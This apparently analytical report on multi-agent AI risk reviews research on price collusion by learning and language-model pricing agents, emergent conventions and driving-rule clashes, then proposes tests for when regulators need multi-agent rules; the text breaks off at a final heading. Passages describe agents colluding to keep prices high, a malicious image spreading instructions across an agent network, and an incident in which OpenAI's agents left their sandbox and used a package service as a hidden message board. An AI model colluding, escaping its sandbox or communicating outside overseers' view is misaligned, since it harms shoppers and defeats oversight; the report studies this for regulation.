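Sources often call such harm emergent. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that arises through the interaction of its components and that nobody can deduce or explain from those components. This is stricter than requiring interaction alone, because it also depends on what an analyst can work out. Anyone who knows that two drivers follow opposite rules can predict that they will get in each other's way, but the harm still requires both drivers. A regulator does better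 to ask whether the harm would occur if each agent acted alone, because the answer doesn't change when analysts get better at predicting.

*Multi-Agent AI Risk Topology Framework* gives the formula f(n) ≠ g(1)·n for harm that is new in kind. It doesn't define g, but if g(1) is the harm from one agent alone, the formula covers any total that isn't n times that amount. This is too broad, because it includes the ten fraudsters with overlapping victims, who rob about 650 people instead of 1,000 but would each do plenty of harm alone.

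### Two drivers and an ambulance

Hammond and colleagues simulated an ambulance coming up behind two cars on a two-lane road. The ambulance can get through only if both cars pull to the same side. Two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, drove the cars. The researchers trained one copy on American driving rules, which they say require cars to yield to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which they say require cars to yield to the left. A second model, GPT-4 Vision, described each road scene in writing, and each copy chose a move without consulting the other.

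The specially trained pair blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for two ordinary copies of GPT-3.5. That gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance, even with so few runs.

The gap may not be entirely due to the clash of rules, though, because the training could also have made the models less reliable. Suppose each driver follows its own rule with probability c and otherwise pulls the wrong way. Drivers with opposite rules block the road when both follow their rules or both break them, which happens with probability

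c² + (1 − c)².

This equals 77.5% when c is about 0.87. Two drivers with the *same* rule would then block the road whenever exactly one of them broke it, with probability 2c(1 − c), or about 22.5%. By this rough estimate, 9 of 40 trials would have failed even if the rules had not clashed. Hammond and colleagues report no trial with two drivers trained on the same rules, which would have measured this failure rate directly.

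They also caution that the experiment is simple and may not reflect real vehicles, which have complex sensors and continuous steering. It does not measure how often self-driving cars would block an ambulance. A current model might work out which country it was in, and two cars that could exchange messages might agree on a side. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication to remove many such failures, except where agents must decide in a split second or where communicating takes too many resources.

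The basic point depends less on the age of the models. If both drivers followed their rules perfectly, c would be 1 and they would block the ambulance every time, so more obedient agents would make this harm worse. Testing either driver alone would reveal no problem, since a single car that pulls to one side leaves the other lane free. Countries solved the problem for human drivers with what is effectively a multi-agent rule, by requiring everyone on the road to follow the same one.

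### Three routes to coordinated behaviour

The drivers fail because they don't coordinate, but in a market, shoppers suffer when sellers coordinate too well. *Multi-Agent AI Risk Topology Framework* describes three ways agents can come to act together. It draws on the idea of an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no participant gains by changing only its own part. Everyone yielding to the left is one equilibrium, and everyone yielding to the right is another.

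The first route is a "sunspot", which is what economists call a public event that affects the outcome only because people act on it. For example, a roadside screen might show red or blue at random, and cars might yield to the right on red and to the left on blue.

The second route is "cheap talk", meaning messages that cost nothing to send and bind nobody. Suppose two pricing agents can attach a code number to their listings. One agent happens to use the number 7 just before it raises its price, the rival raises its price too, and both earn more. After this happens several times, both agents treat 7 as a signal to raise prices, although nobody chose that meaning.

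The working paper calls the third route implicit coordination. The agents need no separate signal, because a price rise both earns money and shows the rival what the seller is willing to do.

The working paper proposes distinguishing the first two routes with a thought experiment in which someone wipes the agents' memories and checks whether they start coordinating again. It assigns a different remedy to each route.

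| Route | After a memory wipe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary public signal | Returns as soon as the signal does | Remove the signal or make it random |
| Signal that gains meaning through repetition | Collapses | Restrict the channel |
| Actions that serve as signals | No result given | Change the environment, such as what sellers can see and when |

Each route is harder to remedy than the one before it. Switching off a screen is easy. Restricting a channel is harder because agents may find a way around it, as OpenAI's agents did before the Hugging Face attack when they used a package service as a message board. The third route has no signal that can be switched off, because sellers have to post prices.

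An investigator who runs the memory test has to decide which memory to wipe, and the result may depend on that choice. A language-model agent keeps information in at least two places, the weights set during training and the written record of what has happened since. If the investigator deleted only the record, the American-trained driver would still yield to the right. Agents that coordinated on a red or blue screen would do so again at once only if the rule for reading the colours survived the wipe.

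Evidence for the second route is thin so far. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-4o agents play four standard games of cooperation. In some runs, they told the agents to communicate each round by sending ten numbers with no set meaning. They measured how random the numbers were on a scale from 0 to 1. In single-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, numbers from a random generator scored 0.98, numbers the agents produced without being told to communicate scored 0.96, and numbers they sent as messages scored 0.39.

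The messages clearly had a pattern, but that doesn't show that they meant anything, since an agent that always sent the numbers one to ten would also score low. The messages were already far from random in single-round games, where the agents had no earlier rounds from which to learn a code. When the games lasted ten rounds, the messages became more predictable in two of the four games and less predictable in the other two. When the games lasted one round, sending numbers made no discernible difference to cooperation in one game, but reduced it in two others when one agent was instructed to be cooperative and the other to be selfish.

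### Group habits that no single agent has

Agents can settle on a shared habit without a leader. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments showing that populations of language-model agents converge on shared conventions, and that a population can develop a bias its members don't have when researchers test them individually.

This sounds paradoxical, but a small invented example shows how it can happen. Suppose 20 agents use two names for the same product, and half of them prefer each name. Two agents meet at random. If they use different names, both switch to the same one, and they choose name A 55% of the time. Each disagreement therefore adds one user of name A or removes one, with a slight tilt towards adding. The chance that the whole group ends up using name A is

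1/(1 + (0.45/0.55)¹⁰),

or about 88%. For a group of 100 agents the exponent is 50 instead of 10, and the chance is above 99.99%. An agent on its own never has a disagreement to resolve, so a tester who asked each agent for its preferred name would find an even split.

A tester could find the tilt by pairing two agents and making them disagree often enough, and could then predict what a larger group would do, so the tilt is not really a property of the group. This is encouraging for regulators because it suggests that small multi-agent tests can sometimes replace large ones. A convention about names is harmless. To count as interaction-only harm, a convention would have to hurt somebody, for example if agents that screen tenants came to share a prejudice.

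An investigator who has only the logs of what agents did can check whether the group was more than a set of separate agents by comparing real groups with shuffled ones. Suppose two warehouse robots each choose the left or right aisle, and each goes left half the time with no visible pattern. If they always choose different aisles, neither log looks unusual on its own. But when the investigator pairs one robot's log from Monday with the other's from Tuesday, the choices differ only half the time. If the robots ignored each other, the chance of their choosing different aisles 20 times in a row would be about one in a million.

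Even this result doesn't prove that one robot responds to the other. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents' decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication. Both robots might be reading the same timetable, a shared input like the fault common to the heating agents. To tell the two explanations apart, the investigator has to change something and observe the effect. Pierucci and colleagues recommend varying what agents can see, the order in which they act and how much they remember. If shortening their memories makes the pattern disappear, memory is probably part of its cause.

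### How pricing programs learn to punish price cuts

Pricing is the best-studied case of this kind of harm. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated market in which two simple learning programs set prices as competing sellers. The programs had no instructions to collude, no way to exchange messages and no knowledge of how the market worked.

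They used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates of long-run profit. Each program could choose among 15 prices, and it remembered both sellers' prices from the previous round. There were 15 × 15 = 225 combinations of previous prices, so its table held 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates, one for every price it might charge in every situation. After each round it revised the estimate it had just used:

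new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation).

The learning rate, α, sets how far one round can move an estimate. The discount factor, δ, sets the weight given to future profit. At the main setting of 0.95, a dollar of profit in the next round counts as 95 cents now. The programs chose prices at random at first, then relied increasingly on their tables.

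Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0 is the profit from ordinary competition and 1 is the profit the two sellers would make as a monopoly. The programs reached between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of settings. When one program cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the earlier level.

A made-up example shows why such a response keeps prices up. Two shops each earn $10 a day at a high price and would earn $6 a day under competition. A shop that undercuts its rival earns $14 for one day. The rival then responds with low prices, and the first shop earns $6 a day for the next five days. Undercutting brings in an extra $4 once and loses $4 on each of five later days. If δ is 0.95 per day, those losses are worth about $17 today, which is more than the $4 gain, so undercutting is unprofitable. If δ is 0.35, they are worth about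 $2, so undercutting is profitable.

The programs behaved much as this reasoning predicts. When Calvano and colleagues lowered δ to 0.35, the profit measure fell to 0.16, and the gaps between the 15 available prices could account for up to about 0.12 of that. Profits also stayed close to the competitive level when the programs had no memory of past prices, because a seller with no record of a price cut can't punish it.

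These results partly fill the gap in the working paper's memory test. Programs that never remember past prices don't learn to keep prices high. But if someone deleted the previous round's prices just once, the programs would still have their 3,375 estimates and could probably return to high prices. If the estimates were deleted too, the programs would have to learn everything again.

Relearning would take a long time, since the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle at a typical setting. That would take more than a year and a half for a shop that changed its price once a minute, and over 2,300 years for one that changed it daily. Calvano and colleagues note that prices start to rise much earlier, but leave the time scale as an open issue.

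Other learning methods don't reliably produce the effect. Bichler and colleagues tested seven standard programs in a market where all shoppers buy from the cheapest seller. After 10 million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings without a method called UCB ended at competitive prices. But two UCB programs paired with each other kept prices close to the maximum allowed. UCB learns only from its own profits and ignores the rival's price, so high prices can arise without learned punishment.

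Calvano and colleagues reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments, and warn that high prices can also come from programs that have failed to learn their most profitable strategy. Shoppers pay the same in both cases, but high prices that come from a failure to learn may correct themselves, because sellers have good reason to replace a program that makes costly mistakes and no such reason to replace one that has learned that price cuts are unprofitable.

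### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, which let economists look for the effect in a real market. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, an early version of their study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) didn't know which stations had adopted the software or when, so they treated sudden changes in how a station set prices as signs of adoption. Most of these changes clustered around the time the software became widely available.

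A simple comparison of adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might adopt the software just when its local market was changing for other reasons. The economists therefore predicted adoption at a brand's stations from adoption decisions at its headquarters, which are less likely to be a response to events in one town.

Hammond and colleagues quote the margin figures from the 2020 version. A station's margin is the gap between its price and the wholesale price of fuel. After adoption, margins rose by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across all stations that had a local competitor. The same increase is a much smaller percentage of the price drivers pay. If a station's margin were 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise would add a little over 2 cents.

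Where margins rose is more informative than how much they rose. They didn't rise at stations without local competitors, so the software wasn't just better at finding what drivers would pay. They also didn't rise in two-station markets where only one station had adopted the software. Together, these findings are what we would expect to see outside the laboratory if the harm arises only when agents interact.

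The economists observed prices but not the software, so the study can't show what the programs had learned. Harrington (2024) identifies a supplier, a2i Systems, whose pricing software German stations widely adopted. If two rival stations rented the same program, the supplier's design might have softened competition between them without either copy learning to punish the other's price cuts. A regulator could then deal with the supplier, but would have no single company to deal with if each station's program had learned separately.

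### Language models as sellers

Language models remove one reason to doubt that learned collusion could happen in practice, because they don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds of training in each market. Fish and colleagues put pairs of GPT-4 agents in a market much like Calvano and colleagues' and ran each market for only 300 rounds. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The researchers told it to maximise long-run profit, but not how demand worked or that its rival was a computer program.

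One experiment compared two sets of instructions for a pricing agent, with 21 runs of each. One set warned the agent not to take actions that would undermine profitability. The other reminded it that pricing below its competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both sets, but the first led to substantially higher prices and to profits close to those of a monopoly. Neither set mentioned collusion, so a regulator who read the instructions would have found nothing suspicious.

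To find out why the agents avoided price cuts, Fish and colleagues reran the simulations from an earlier round after replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set much higher prices. This is good evidence that worry about a price war can raise prices, but it is less clear how often it did so in the original runs, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' notes mentioned a price war. In an August 2026 revision, they report that their main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

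Sellers can coordinate on more than prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language-model firms with lasting memory divided up the markets for several products and specialised without exchanging messages.

Identical agents may collude more easily than the mix of agents that real companies would use. Keppo, Li and colleagues tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), using agents built on DeepSeek-R1, a freely available model. They varied how far ahead the agents planned, what data the agents could see and how many competed.

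| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| One large and one small version of the model | 21% |
| One language model and one Q-learning program that kept learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
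| Five patient agents | 3% |

Prices rose further with three sellers than with two, then fell sharply as more joined. No single growth formula describes this harm.

Differences between sellers often helped shoppers, but a difference in model size hardly did. The larger model led and the smaller one followed. Keppo and colleagues conclude that pairing a language model with a Q-learning program disrupts collusion entirely, because the pair never settled into a stable arrangement. But shoppers facing the pair that kept learning would still have paid 8% more than under competition, about the same markup as in the two mixed markets where Keppo and colleagues rate collusion as medium.

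How agents are deployed also affects whether prices stay high. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, agents that set a price every round, using a full history that included the rival's prices, could keep prices high. Pairs of agents that saw only a summary of past results and revised their plan every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices. When the researchers paired different kinds of agent, one sometimes held its price high while the other sold just below it, and both prices stayed above cost.

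These experiments qualify the working paper's view that the third route leaves nothing to remove. A company can't stop posting prices, but it can limit what its agent remembers and sees, and how often it reacts. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, restricting one agent's data cut the price increase from 22% to 7%. But a company that makes more money from high prices won't limit its own agent unless a rule requires it to.

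An easier measure would be to instruct agents not to collude. Keppo and colleagues report that agents built on GPT-5-mini responded to such instructions, but Pierucci and colleagues cite work in which prohibitions in the prompt alone could fail when collusion was profitable. A regulator could reasonably ask for the instruction but shouldn't assume that it works.

### Whether competition law already covers this

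One objection is that none of this needs new rules. Competition law has governed how firms deal with one another for more than a century, so it is already a set of multi-agent rules. It applies when firms agree on prices and have their agents carry out the agreement.

The objection fails where there is no agreement. The main American prohibition, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, applies to a contract, combination or conspiracy. Courts have long held that firms don't break it merely by watching one another and charging the same price. A claimant needs further evidence that points to an agreement, such as secret meetings or conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone. The EU's prohibition, like Britain's, covers agreements and concerted practices, but European courts let a firm adapt intelligently to what its competitors do or are likely to do, which is roughly what a pricing agent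 does.

American officials are unlikely to accept ignorance of the software as an excuse. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A company that can't explain its pricing agent may therefore get no credit for its compliance programme. But Glad was talking about how seriously a company takes the law, and a prosecutor would still have to prove an agreement.

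This limit exists because a shop owner can hardly ignore a rival's posted prices, and a judge who found the owner's prices unlawful would struggle to say what the owner should do instead. The argument is weaker for software, because a court or regulator could order a company to shorten its agent's memory or withhold some data on rivals, and could first test the effect in a simulation. The order might still do damage in a market where agents use the same data to undercut one another.

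California is one of two states that have recently changed their laws on pricing algorithms. Its AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a tool that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. The law forbids using or distributing such a tool as part of a conspiracy, which was already largely unlawful. It also forbids anyone who uses or distributes one to coerce another person into adopting the price it recommends.

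AB 325's larger change may be procedural. It requires a complaint under California's main competition statute to make an agreement plausible, but not to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. More cases should therefore survive long enough for claimants to obtain companies' internal records, including the instructions the companies gave their agents. Claimants still have to prove a conspiracy to win under the ban on conspiracies.

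New York's law, in force since December 2025, goes further but covers only residential rents. It targets software that gathers and processes information from several landlords and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents on such recommendations breaks the law, so enforcers don't have to prove a separate agreement between landlords. A different New York law requires many sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. This may help a shopper who is charged more than her neighbour, but it doesn't address two agents keeping prices high for everyone.

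Both states were responding to rivals feeding their data to one supplier. The federal case against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, was also about shared information. Keppo and colleagues read their results on data access as experimental support for that case. In their experiment, some agents could see a rival's past prices and others couldn't, but no supplier pooled anyone's data.

The two shops from the start of this report fall largely outside these laws. New York's rule on rents doesn't apply to them. If each shop runs its own pricing program on public prices, the programs may not count as a common algorithm under California's law. If both rent the same program, it probably counts as one, but the shops still break the law only if somebody conspires or coerces.

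## Tests for deciding which risks need multi-agent rules

The two shops' pricing agents can overcharge shoppers while both shops obey the law, so protecting shoppers would require a rule about how the agents affect each other. A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of medicine needs no such rule. Regulators have to tell these cases apart, preferably before anyone is harmed, and five tests could help them.

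| Test | Question | Answer that points to multi-agent rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Does harm more than double when the number of users or agents doubles? | Yes |
| Same mechanism | Could the risk arise in essentially the same way with one AI system? | No |
| Isolation | Would the harm remain if each agent ran alone? | No |
| Full compliance | Would the harm remain if every agent met its own standard? | Yes |
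| Reach | Can any one organisation control all the agents involved? | No |

The scaling test comes from *Multi-Agent AI Risk Topology Framework*, and the same-mechanism test is the rule Hammond and colleagues use to limit the scope of their survey. The isolation test derives from statistics and epidemiology. The full-compliance test rephrases as a question the common warning that safe agents can make up an unsafe system. The reach test adapts Reid and colleagues' tiers, which sort deployments by how much governance the agents share.

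### The working paper's formulas

*Multi-Agent AI Risk Topology Framework* gives a formula and a short explanation for each of three classes of harm. Its multi-agent framework covers only the superlinear and emergent classes.

| Class | Gloss | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | "2× users → 2× harm" | f(n) = n |
| Superlinear | "N orchestrated > N × single" | f(n) > n |
| Emergent | "Qualitatively new outcomes" | f(n) ≠ g(1)·n |

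The paper defines neither f nor g. The natural reading is that f(n) is the total harm from n users or agents, and g(1) is the harm from one agent alone. If we measure harm in units of one agent's harm, g(1) is 1 and the condition for emergent harm becomes f(n) ≠ n. Every superlinear harm meets that condition, because its f(n) is greater than n. The formula therefore can't distinguish harm that is new in kind from a larger amount of a familiar harm.

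The paper also has no class for harm that grows less than proportionally, so its emergent class includes the earlier fraudsters with overlapping victims. A different inequality wouldn't solve the problem, because it would still compare amounts. To tell whether a harm is new in kind, an analyst has to describe it and check whether one agent can cause it.

The superlinear formula, f(n) > n, has a smaller defect. Suppose the harm per agent rises from one unit to three as soon as a second agent is present and then stays at that level. Ten agents do 30 units of harm and twenty do 60. Both totals exceed n, so the harm is superlinear according to the formula. But doubling the number of agents only doubles the harm, so an analyst who used that test would call it proportional. The gloss suggests a third comparison, between N agents that work together and N that work separately.

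The paper arranges risks by what makes agents behave alike, from an outside signal at one end to the agents' own interaction at the other. It recommends removing or randomising a harmful outside signal, such as the roadside screen that tells cars which way to yield. But it gives no growth formula for these risks, so a reader can't tell whether they fall inside the framework.

### Many markets with two sellers each

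Take the earlier example of a town whose two petrol stations have pricing agents that keep prices high, and suppose drivers there pay an extra $1,000 a week. If there are m identical towns, too far apart for anyone to drive between them, the total is $1,000 × m. The number of agents, n, is 2m, so

H(n) = $500 × n.

The overcharge is exactly proportional to n. Measured in units of $500, f(n) = n, so under the working paper's formula for linear harm it counts as technology proliferation. But an agent whose rival has no agent causes no overcharge, so g(1) is zero and f(n) ≠ g(1)·n. The same harm therefore falls outside the multi-agent framework under one formula and inside it under the other.

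How the harm grows also depends on where new agents appear. Suppose a country has 100 of these towns, and each of its 200 stations is equally likely to adopt an agent, whatever its rival does. If a share s of stations have an agent, both stations in a given town have one with probability s².

| Share of stations with an agent | Agents | Towns where both stations have one | Weekly overcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
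| 10% | 20 | 1 | $1,000 |
| 20% | 40 | 4 | $4,000 |
| 40% | 80 | 16 | $16,000 |
| 100% | 200 | 100 | $100,000 |

Doubling the number of agents now quadruples the expected harm, although what happens within each town hasn't changed. A regulator who compared small and large countries where every station had an agent would find harm proportional to the number of agents, while one who watched agents spread through a single country would find harm growing faster than their number.

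The scaling test also fails in the other direction, as it did when many of a chatbot's new users were ill. Measuring each group of users separately corrects that error, but more data on growth can't correct the test's error in the towns, because growth there really is proportional.

### Agents together and agents alone

The isolation test avoids this difficulty by keeping the number of agents fixed and comparing two arrangements of them. Statisticians make a similar comparison to estimate a treatment's effect. For each patient i, they define two potential outcomes, Yᵢ(1) if the patient takes a medicine and Yᵢ(0) if not. The difference between them is the medicine's effect on that patient.

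This definition requires an assumption called *no interference*, which means that a unit's potential outcomes do not depend on other units' treatments (*A First Course in Causal Inference*, 2023). For example, one patient's headache pill doesn't affect another patient's headache. But as Hudgens and Halloran note in *Toward Causal Inference With Interference* (2008), the assumption fails for infectious diseases, since a vaccine can also protect people who didn't get it. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) relaxes the assumption by letting each unit's outcome depend on the treatments of all units.

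The same idea works for AI agents. Let H(all) be the harm when all n agents run together, and let H₁ be the harm when only agent 1 runs, H₂ when only agent 2 runs, and so on. The part of the harm that comes from interaction is

I = H(all) − (H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ).

| Example | Harm if each ran alone, added up | Harm together | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with two million users | 200 people | 200 people | 0 |
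| Ten fraudsters with overlapping victims | 1,000 people | 650 people | −350 |
| 200 agents that pass mistakes to one another | 4 agents affected | 20 agents affected | +16 |
| Pricing agents in 100 towns | $0 a week | $100,000 a week | +$100,000 |

In the chatbot example, each user's conversation counts as a separate agent. If no agent does harm alone but the group does, the harm is interaction-only, as in the example of the 100 towns. The working paper's explanation of N orchestrated agents describes this comparison well, but its formula, f(n) > n, omits it.

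To test a petrol station's pricing agent "alone", the tester should keep the rival station but replace its agent, for example with a human manager. Removing the rival station would hide the effect of the agents, because a station with no competitor can charge a monopoly price whether a person or a program sets it. The German petrol market provided this comparison without an experiment. Margins did not rise in two-station towns where only one station had adopted pricing software.

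Testing every arrangement is seldom possible. Ten agents that can each be on or off have 1,024 arrangements, and twenty have more than a million. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (Ogburn and VanderWeele, 2014) describes a common simplification called partial interference, in which units affect one another only within separate blocks. The paper notes that the effective sample size is then the number of blocks. Each two-station town is a block with four arrangements, and a study of 200 stations in 100 of these towns has an effective sample size of 100.

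Ogburn and VanderWeele also distinguish three mechanisms of interference, and each calls for a different kind of rule. In direct interference, one unit's treatment affects another's outcome, as when one person's AI-written report delays the answer to another person's. A limit on the number of reports would help. In contagion, one unit's outcome affects the outcomes of others, as when an agent passes its mistake on to other agents. The remedy is to isolate the affected agent. In allocational interference, the treatment sorts units into groups whose members affect one another. A marketplace that decides which sellers' agents meet in each auction could change how it forms the groups.

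### Dependent happenings

The isolation test rests on a distinction drawn in 1916 by Ronald Ross, a British doctor who studied malaria. He called an event a dependent happening if its frequency depends on how many people it has already affected, and an independent happening, such as an accident, if it doesn't. His examples of dependent happenings included infectious diseases, but also membership of trade unions and political parties, where members recruit others.

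Cases of wrong advice about medicines are independent of one another, but some attacks on AI agents are dependent, because one compromised agent can compromise others. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which a single malicious image set off instructions that spread through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps needed to compromise the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. If the number of compromised agents doubled in each round, one agent could compromise a million in about 20 rounds and two million in 21.

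Ross's category doesn't match multi-agent risk exactly. Harm from pricing agents requires a rival that responds, but it doesn't require an earlier victim. The surge of sexualised images on X was a dependent happening, because each picture Grok posted could prompt people to request more, but it involved only one AI system. A regulator who uses the isolation test therefore has to specify whether to isolate the agents or their users.

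In the 1990s the epidemiologists Halloran and Struchiner built on Ross's idea by separating a vaccine's direct effect on people who receive it from its indirect effect on people who don't. *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (2015) gives estimates of both for a cholera vaccine. Vaccination prevented an estimated 3.64 cases a year per 1,000 recipients where 30% of people were vaccinated, but only 1.30 where 50% were, probably because unvaccinated people were already safer when more of their neighbours were vaccinated. The estimated indirect effect of the higher coverage was 2.81 fewer cases per 1,000 unvaccinated people, though this figure is imprecise.

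Even the effect of treating one person therefore changed with the number of other people treated. Similarly, if a company tests a pricing agent in a market where few rivals have one, the result is correct for that level of adoption but may be wrong a year later if more rivals have adopted one.

### What counts as the same mechanism

A regulator can apply the same-mechanism test to a written description of a risk, without any data, but two careful people may disagree about what "essentially" covers. The survey by Hammond and colleagues also describes its subject more broadly, as risks that emerge, are much more challenging, or are qualitatively different when there are several agents. A risk that one system can cause, but that is much harder to manage with several, fits this description but may fail the strict rule.

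One of the paper's own experiments falls in this gap. GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 BuzzFeed articles, each time in a different style, and was tested on ten factual questions about each article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. One model did all the rewriting, so a single user could cause the same loss by asking one chatbot for eight rewrites. Under the strict rule, this is not a multi-agent risk. But when eight news sites copy from one another, nobody may know how many times an article has been rewritten, which makes the loss much harder to notice and correct.

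### What full compliance assumes

The rewriting experiment also illustrates the full-compliance test. If each rewrite lost the same share of the remaining facts, the fall from 96% to 60% works out to about 6% per rewrite. If a standard allowed each news site's agent to lose up to 7%, all eight agents would comply, yet the last article would still give readers wrong answers to about two in five questions. A current model would probably lose less per rewrite, but small losses would add up over a longer chain.

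Hammond and colleagues warn that a system can work as intended locally while contributing to significant harm globally. Pierucci and colleagues argue that agents that would not spread misinformation on their own may amplify a false belief as a group. Reid and colleagues conclude that when a failure cannot be broken down into failures of individual agents, governance has to target the system of interacting agents.

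The result depends heavily on the standard, however. The earlier cap on dangerous advice would allow a chatbot with 100 million users to give such advice to 10,000 people a year. A regulator can avoid misreading the result by comparing the harm with the total that the standards allow. If chatbots that had all passed their tests gave dangerous advice to 30,000 people instead, the excess would need another explanation.

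The opposite mistake is possible when a standard already takes other agents into account. Suppose India required every car's software to yield to the left for ambulances. Full compliance would keep the road clear, so the test would point to single-agent governance. But the requirement works only because it is the same for every car, which makes it a multi-agent rule written into each car's specification. The test is useful only if an agent's "own standard" is one that a tester can check without knowing what other agents do.

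### Who can control the agents

The reach test checks whether one organisation has "unilateral reach" over every agent in a deployment, as in the deployments that Reid and colleagues consider easiest to govern. The result depends on where a company uses its agents, so it can change even when the technology does not. For example, a purchasing agent that deals only with its owner's stock system is within the owner's reach, but if the owner connects it to a marketplace, it will also deal with agents outside that reach.

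*Multi-Agent AI Risk Topology Framework* applies a similar idea to governments. It predicts gaps wherever agents interact across a wider area than any single regulator can observe. This criterion doesn't depend on how fast harm grows, so it is a second boundary that can conflict with the paper's first. For example, colluding agents in an international marketplace might do exactly proportional harm and still operate beyond what any national regulator can observe.

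The reach test is about who can act, so a regulator has to establish separately whether the systems interact. For example, the 20,000 small firms that each run their own copy of a health chatbot have no common controller, but their chatbots never affect one another.

### Seven cases compared

In the table, "Multi" means a test points to multi-agent rules, and "Single" means it points to single-agent governance. The entries assume a hosted chatbot with a stable mix of users, a flood of reports that brings reviewers close to their limit, and pricing agents and cars from separate companies. In the full compliance test, only harm beyond what the agents' own standards allow counts.

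| Case | Scaling | Same mechanism | Isolation | Full compliance | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's medical advice | Single | Single | Single | Single | Single |
| Faulty model update | Single | Single | Single | Single | Single |
| Flood of AI-written reports | Multi | Single | Multi | Multi | Multi |
| One operator's fake accounts | Unknown | Single | Multi | Single | Single |
| Pricing agents | Depends | Multi | Multi | Multi | Multi |
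| Incompatible driving rules | Depends | Multi | Multi | Multi | Multi |
| Hugging Face incident | Unknown | Unclear | Unclear | Single | Single |

The tests agree about the chatbot, but the reach result would change if many firms ran their own copies of an open-weight model. They also agree about the flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so the update could meet the existing standard and still do harm, but a better standard for that one model would have been enough. For a faulty update to a million heating agents, the isolation test gives different results for the failure and the delay that follows. Each agent would fail the same way if it ran alone, which points to single-agent governance, but households wait longer because they compete for the same engineers.

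The tests give different results for the flood of reports because a single system could send thousands and overload the volunteers who check them just as badly. When the reports come from many separate senders, no sender causes the overload alone. Full compliance by every sender wouldn't prevent it either, as the maintainers of curl discovered when good reports began to take up hours of their day. Nobody controls all the senders, but the project controls how it accepts reports. The easiest remedy is therefore a limit on incoming reports, which a reach test would miss if it looked only for control over agents.

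For the fake accounts, suppose a restaurant owner uses 200 AI agents to post reviews and reply to one another so that the restaurant seems popular. One glowing review would persuade few people, so the false impression of agreement disappears when an agent acts alone. But one AI system could write for all 200 accounts, each account breaks the review site's ban on fake reviews, and the owner controls them all. Existing rules against deception therefore cover the case, and it needs no new rule about how agents interact, though the review site will still have to compare accounts to find the pattern. The reach test is limited here because the owner can stop the harm but doesn't want to.

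The scaling test gives no stable answer for pricing agents because the overcharge can grow in proportion to the number of towns, grow with the square of the number of agents, or fall as more sellers join one market. The driving case is similar because the harm depends on the mix of rules, so the number of cars that follow either rule predicts the harm poorly. If a share s of cars yields to the left and the rest yield to the right, two cars that meet at random clash with probability 2s(1 − s). Raising s from 5% to 10% nearly doubles the rate of clashes, from 9.5% to 18%, but raising it from 50% to 100% eliminates them.

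The Hugging Face incident is the hardest to classify. There is no measure of how the harm grew with the number of agents, and a single agent might have managed the break-in. A standard that kept each agent in its sandbox would have prevented the attack, and OpenAI controlled every agent, so the full-compliance and reach tests both point to single-agent governance. But the full-compliance test shows only what would happen if agents met the standard, and these agents didn't. A regulator could reasonably want a second safeguard, such as blocking the agents' shared message board, which would be a rule about interaction even though only one company would have to follow it.

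### Testing before harm occurs

A regulator can apply the reach and same-mechanism tests first, because both need only a description of the system and of who runs it. The isolation and full-compliance tests require running the agents. A developer can check each agent against its own standard, put those that pass into a simulated market or road network, and measure the harm. The simulation can be small; in the driving example, two cars are enough to reveal the clash.

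For a service about to open to agents, a two-stage trial like those epidemiologists use for vaccines would give better evidence. Suppose an online marketplace sets up 20 separate test markets. It lets 30% of sellers use pricing agents in ten markets picked at random, and 60% in the other ten. Within each market, it also picks those sellers at random. If sellers without agents charge more in the 60% markets than in the 30% markets, the agents are probably affecting prices beyond their own. The trial could miss a small effect because it would have only 20 observations, however many sales the marketplace recorded.

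Simulations and trials also cover only the agents that take part in them. Once the service opens, customers may bring agents the developer has never seen. Pierucci and colleagues recommend comparing simulated results with data from real deployments, and treat a mismatch as a sign that the simulation left something out or that something distorted the real data. A regulator could make this comparison a condition of early approval.

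The scaling test is the least useful before release because it requires measurements at several group sizes. By the time a regulator has these from real use, people have already been harmed at each size. Simulations avoid this harm, but regulators can't safely extrapolate their results far beyond the largest group tested.

### When a proportional risk changes as it grows

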